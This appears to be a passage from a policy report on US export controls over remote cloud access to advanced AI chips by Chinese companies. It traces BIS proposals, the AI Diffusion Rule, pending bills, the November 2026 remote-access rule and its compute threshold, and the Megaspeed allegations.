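The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instructions on AI training reports and resellers and the interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

The revocation did not affect Trump's Executive Order 13984, which had called for the identity checks and special measures. BIS had cited that order, not Biden's, in the proposal's formal list of legal authorities. BIS could therefore have continued with those parts of the proposal, but the order that called for the training reports had been revoked. A March notice from the White House (2025) named both orders among the steps taken under the hacking emergency, but this did not reinstate Biden's order.

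AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in a copy dated 18 March 2025. There is no sign that BIS finalized or formally withdrew it by the end of 2026, so it appears to have stalled without binding any provider. The remote-access rule of November 2026 imposes an export-control license requirement for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it did not finalize the 2024 proposal.

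## From the AI Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 remote-access rule

Under the 2024 proposal, a Chinese company could still have rented controlled chips if it gave its real name. BIS first required a license for large rentals of that kind in November 2026. It did so by regulating the delivery and use of the chips, and it left the cloud service itself outside the EAR.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 guidance

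BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for favored countries and companies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, one license exception covered 18 allies and partners, and approved operators could have built data centers abroad under a single authorization. The rule also added a control on the weights of some AI models.

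The AI Diffusion Rule took only limited steps toward restricting cloud access, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). Its control on model weights might have affected some customers who wanted to move a finished model out of the data center at the end of a rental, but a cloud company could still have rented out its chips without exporting anything.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would rescind it. At the same time, it issued guidance warning that a supplier might need a license to deliver chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew the company would use them to train models for Chinese customers with weapons or military-intelligence purposes. The guidance applied existing restrictions on those activities to AI training and left ordinary commercial rentals lawful.

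The announcement also left some doubt about the headquarters test, which the AI Diffusion Rule had moved to a different section of the EAR. A year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that the test predated the rule and still applied. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), data centers that had received chips without a required license could keep using them until further notice.

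### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would change the law that had kept rentals outside export controls. In essence, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located elsewhere. It would let BIS regulate such access as it regulates exports. The bill itself would not ban any rentals, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

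The House passed a first version of the bill in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, two Republican and two Democratic senators backed the Senate version, S. 3519. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued its own rule in November.

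Tan says the bill would close two gaps, which let Chinese companies rent chips in third countries and in the United States. He thinks they mostly rented in third countries, probably because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. He expects that some of these customers would consider American data centers if BIS restricted only foreign ones.

The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 is milder. It provides for voluntary reporting, so a cloud company could take part and still rent to anyone.

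### Conditions on chips sold to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached a condition about remote access to some chip licenses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. To qualify, chips had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit.

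An exporter who wants this treatment must certify that the buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is based there. The data center must also limit the computing it rents out, both for training models and for running them.

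These conditions applied only to data centers inside China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the same chips, while a Singaporean cloud company could buy them and rent them to the subsidiary without conditions. BIS could have attached similar conditions to chips bound for Southeast Asia. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used this power, probably because it did not consider remote access an imminent threat.

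### How the November 2026 rule works

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its main provision adds section 744.24 to the EAR. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the section as a "logical extension" of the headquarters test. The older test depends on who receives a chip, and the new section's requirements also depend on whom the recipient will serve.

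Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips now needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Indirect access counts too, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million TPP, added up across the chips involved.

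The rule deals with the old problem that a rental is a service, not an export, by regulating the chip before the rental begins. When Nvidia or a server maker ships chips to a cloud company in Malaysia, the shipment is an export or reexport, so BIS can condition its approval on how the cloud company will use them. CSET had warned in 2024 that Chinese customers would leave American clouds for foreign ones, but this control applies to both as long as they use chips under US jurisdiction.

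"Knowledge" has its usual meaning under the EAR, and the government expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence", including on customers' direct and indirect owners.

A data center might also start serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use within a foreign country can count as an in-country transfer even if the item never moves. An operator in Malaysia who bought chips for local customers would therefore need a license before using them to serve a Chinese company above the limit. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator who took no part in the original sale.

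Operators cannot always stay below the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. But if it connected the chips closely enough to train one model, the facilities might count as linked data centers.

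Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks posts for a social media feed or products for an online shop, because the government reasoned that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which according to Tan has also used chips in Southeast Asia to train language models. Its cloud provider would need to know which chips were running recommender systems and which were training language models. SIIA told BIS in its 2024 comment that providers cannot see what their customers are running. A provider may therefore have to rely on what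 the customer tells it.

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the rule is not a ban. This policy is also more lenient than the one for chip sales. A cloud company may get permission to serve a Beijing company in Singapore, but the Beijing company's own subsidiary there faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy the chips.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The government says that chips sent to these countries have a higher than normal risk of being diverted to places where they are not allowed. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Exempt companies must still comply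 with section 744.24, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Singapore without a destination license but still needs a license to serve a large Chinese customer there.

### Chips in American data centers

Section 744.24 does not cover rentals from data centers inside the United States. Its license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A chip that an American supplier delivers to a data center in Virginia is not exported, because it never leaves the country. A later change of customer is not an in-country transfer either, because the EAR uses that term for transfers within a foreign country. The preamble's reference to data centers "wherever located" might suggest broader coverage, but elsewhere in the preamble the government describes its targets as "overseas" and "foreign" data centers.

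Tan had pointed out the same limit in existing law, under which a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Bringing these rentals under export controls would probably require the Remote Access Security Act or another new law.

For the Beijing company that wants a thousand H100s, the position is now as follows.

| How the company gets the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
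|---|---|---|
| Its Singapore subsidiary buys them | License required, presumption of denial | The same |
| A cloud company buys new chips and rents them to it in Singapore | No license required for an ordinary commercial rental | License required, case-by-case review |
| A cloud company in Singapore is already renting them to it | No license required for an ordinary commercial rental | Operator must obtain a license within 90 days or risk losing future supplies |
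| A cloud company rents them to it in Virginia | No license required for an ordinary commercial rental | The same |

### How much computing the limit allows

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12 million equals roughly 760 H100s. The Beijing company's order is therefore just large enough to need a license. If it rented older chips with a TPP of 4,800, the limit would equal 2,500 chips.

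Dividing the limit by the bit length turns it back into trillions of operations per second. For 16-bit calculations:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second at peak

At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need about 10.6 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. With 8-bit calculations, they would run twice as fast and need 5.3 years.

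The limit is therefore far too low to single out the largest training runs. By CNAS's 2024 estimates, it covers the clusters needed for leading general models but not most of those needed for specialized ones. It applies whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, since the government wants to restrict both. A provider can apply such a limit by counting chips, without looking at the customer's work.

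Several known rentals are well above the limit. Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, INF Tech's rental would be three times the limit and Tencent's about twenty times.

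Tan thought INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. If he is right, the rule restricts some customers who could not build a frontier model anyway. A higher limit would have spared them, but it would also have let a larger developer divide its work among more data centers.

### Megaspeed

The week before BIS issued the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The rentals were generally lawful at the time, but it was illegal to send controlled chips to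 China without a license.

Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* reports that Megaspeed imported more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and that 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, reached China. That many chips would be more than 300 times the new limit. The figure shows how many chips a single intermediary in the region may have been able to obtain, but because it concerns alleged smuggling, it does not measure how much computing power Megaspeed rented out.

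Megaspeed denies the allegations. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has also said investigators debunked the claims in 2025.

The official investigations continue. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments say their investigations began with suspicious activity they identified in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025.

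Section 744.24 would have added little against smuggling, which was already illegal. The new license requirement for Singapore and Malaysia is more relevant, because it lets BIS examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave the supplier.

### Who wrote the rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text, according to a 2026 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*. (A recent executive order substitutes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone but BIS.

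The statement came out during a public quarrel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce had apparently worked on the rule before then. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was completing it. The rule has the same legal force whoever wrote it, because BIS issued it, but BIS now has to interpret and enforce a complicated text that it says others wrote.

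### Objections to the rule

The legal dispute is mostly about whether data centers could lawfully serve Chinese customers before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), writes that export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing remote access, and cites the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. In its view, the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

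BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating new deliveries, because it has long set conditions on how buyers may use exported goods. Its case is weaker if an operator received its chips lawfully and keeps serving the same Chinese customer, since it is hard to point to any new export or change of use. That may be why BIS threatens those operators in the preamble with restrictions on future exports. The threat is still serious for a company that needs new chips every few years. Many Chinese rentals in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, according to Tan, so operators may have to choose between breaking a contract and losing their supplier.

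Enforcement will be difficult. Tan, writing about cloud controls in general six months before the rule, noted that Chinese customers could hide behind shell companies, mask their internet addresses or split their work among several clusters. He also cited findings by federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office that BIS was already stretched by its work on physical exports. Cloud companies would have to do most of the checking, and the cost might lead some foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead. Tan added that Chinese suppliers had few chips to export for now, so this risk is greater after 2027.

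The US government addresses the enforcement problem by pressuring host countries. If these countries tolerate evasion, the government may respond with import restrictions or tighter rules on chip exports, and it can put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. This may persuade host governments to cooperate, but it will also add to the resentment that Tan expected from Southeast Asian countries over American control of data centers on their soil.

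China could retaliate as well. When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two sides then suspended both measures for a year. The new rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping.

The government argues that these risks are worth accepting because advanced models could help hostile states develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation, and because a ban on selling chips achieves little if the same companies can rent them in a neighboring country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step toward closing loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The argument that renting undermines the sales ban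 is strong, but it applies equally to chips in Virginia. If Chinese developers move their work there, American agencies can at least use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information about them from the cloud companies.
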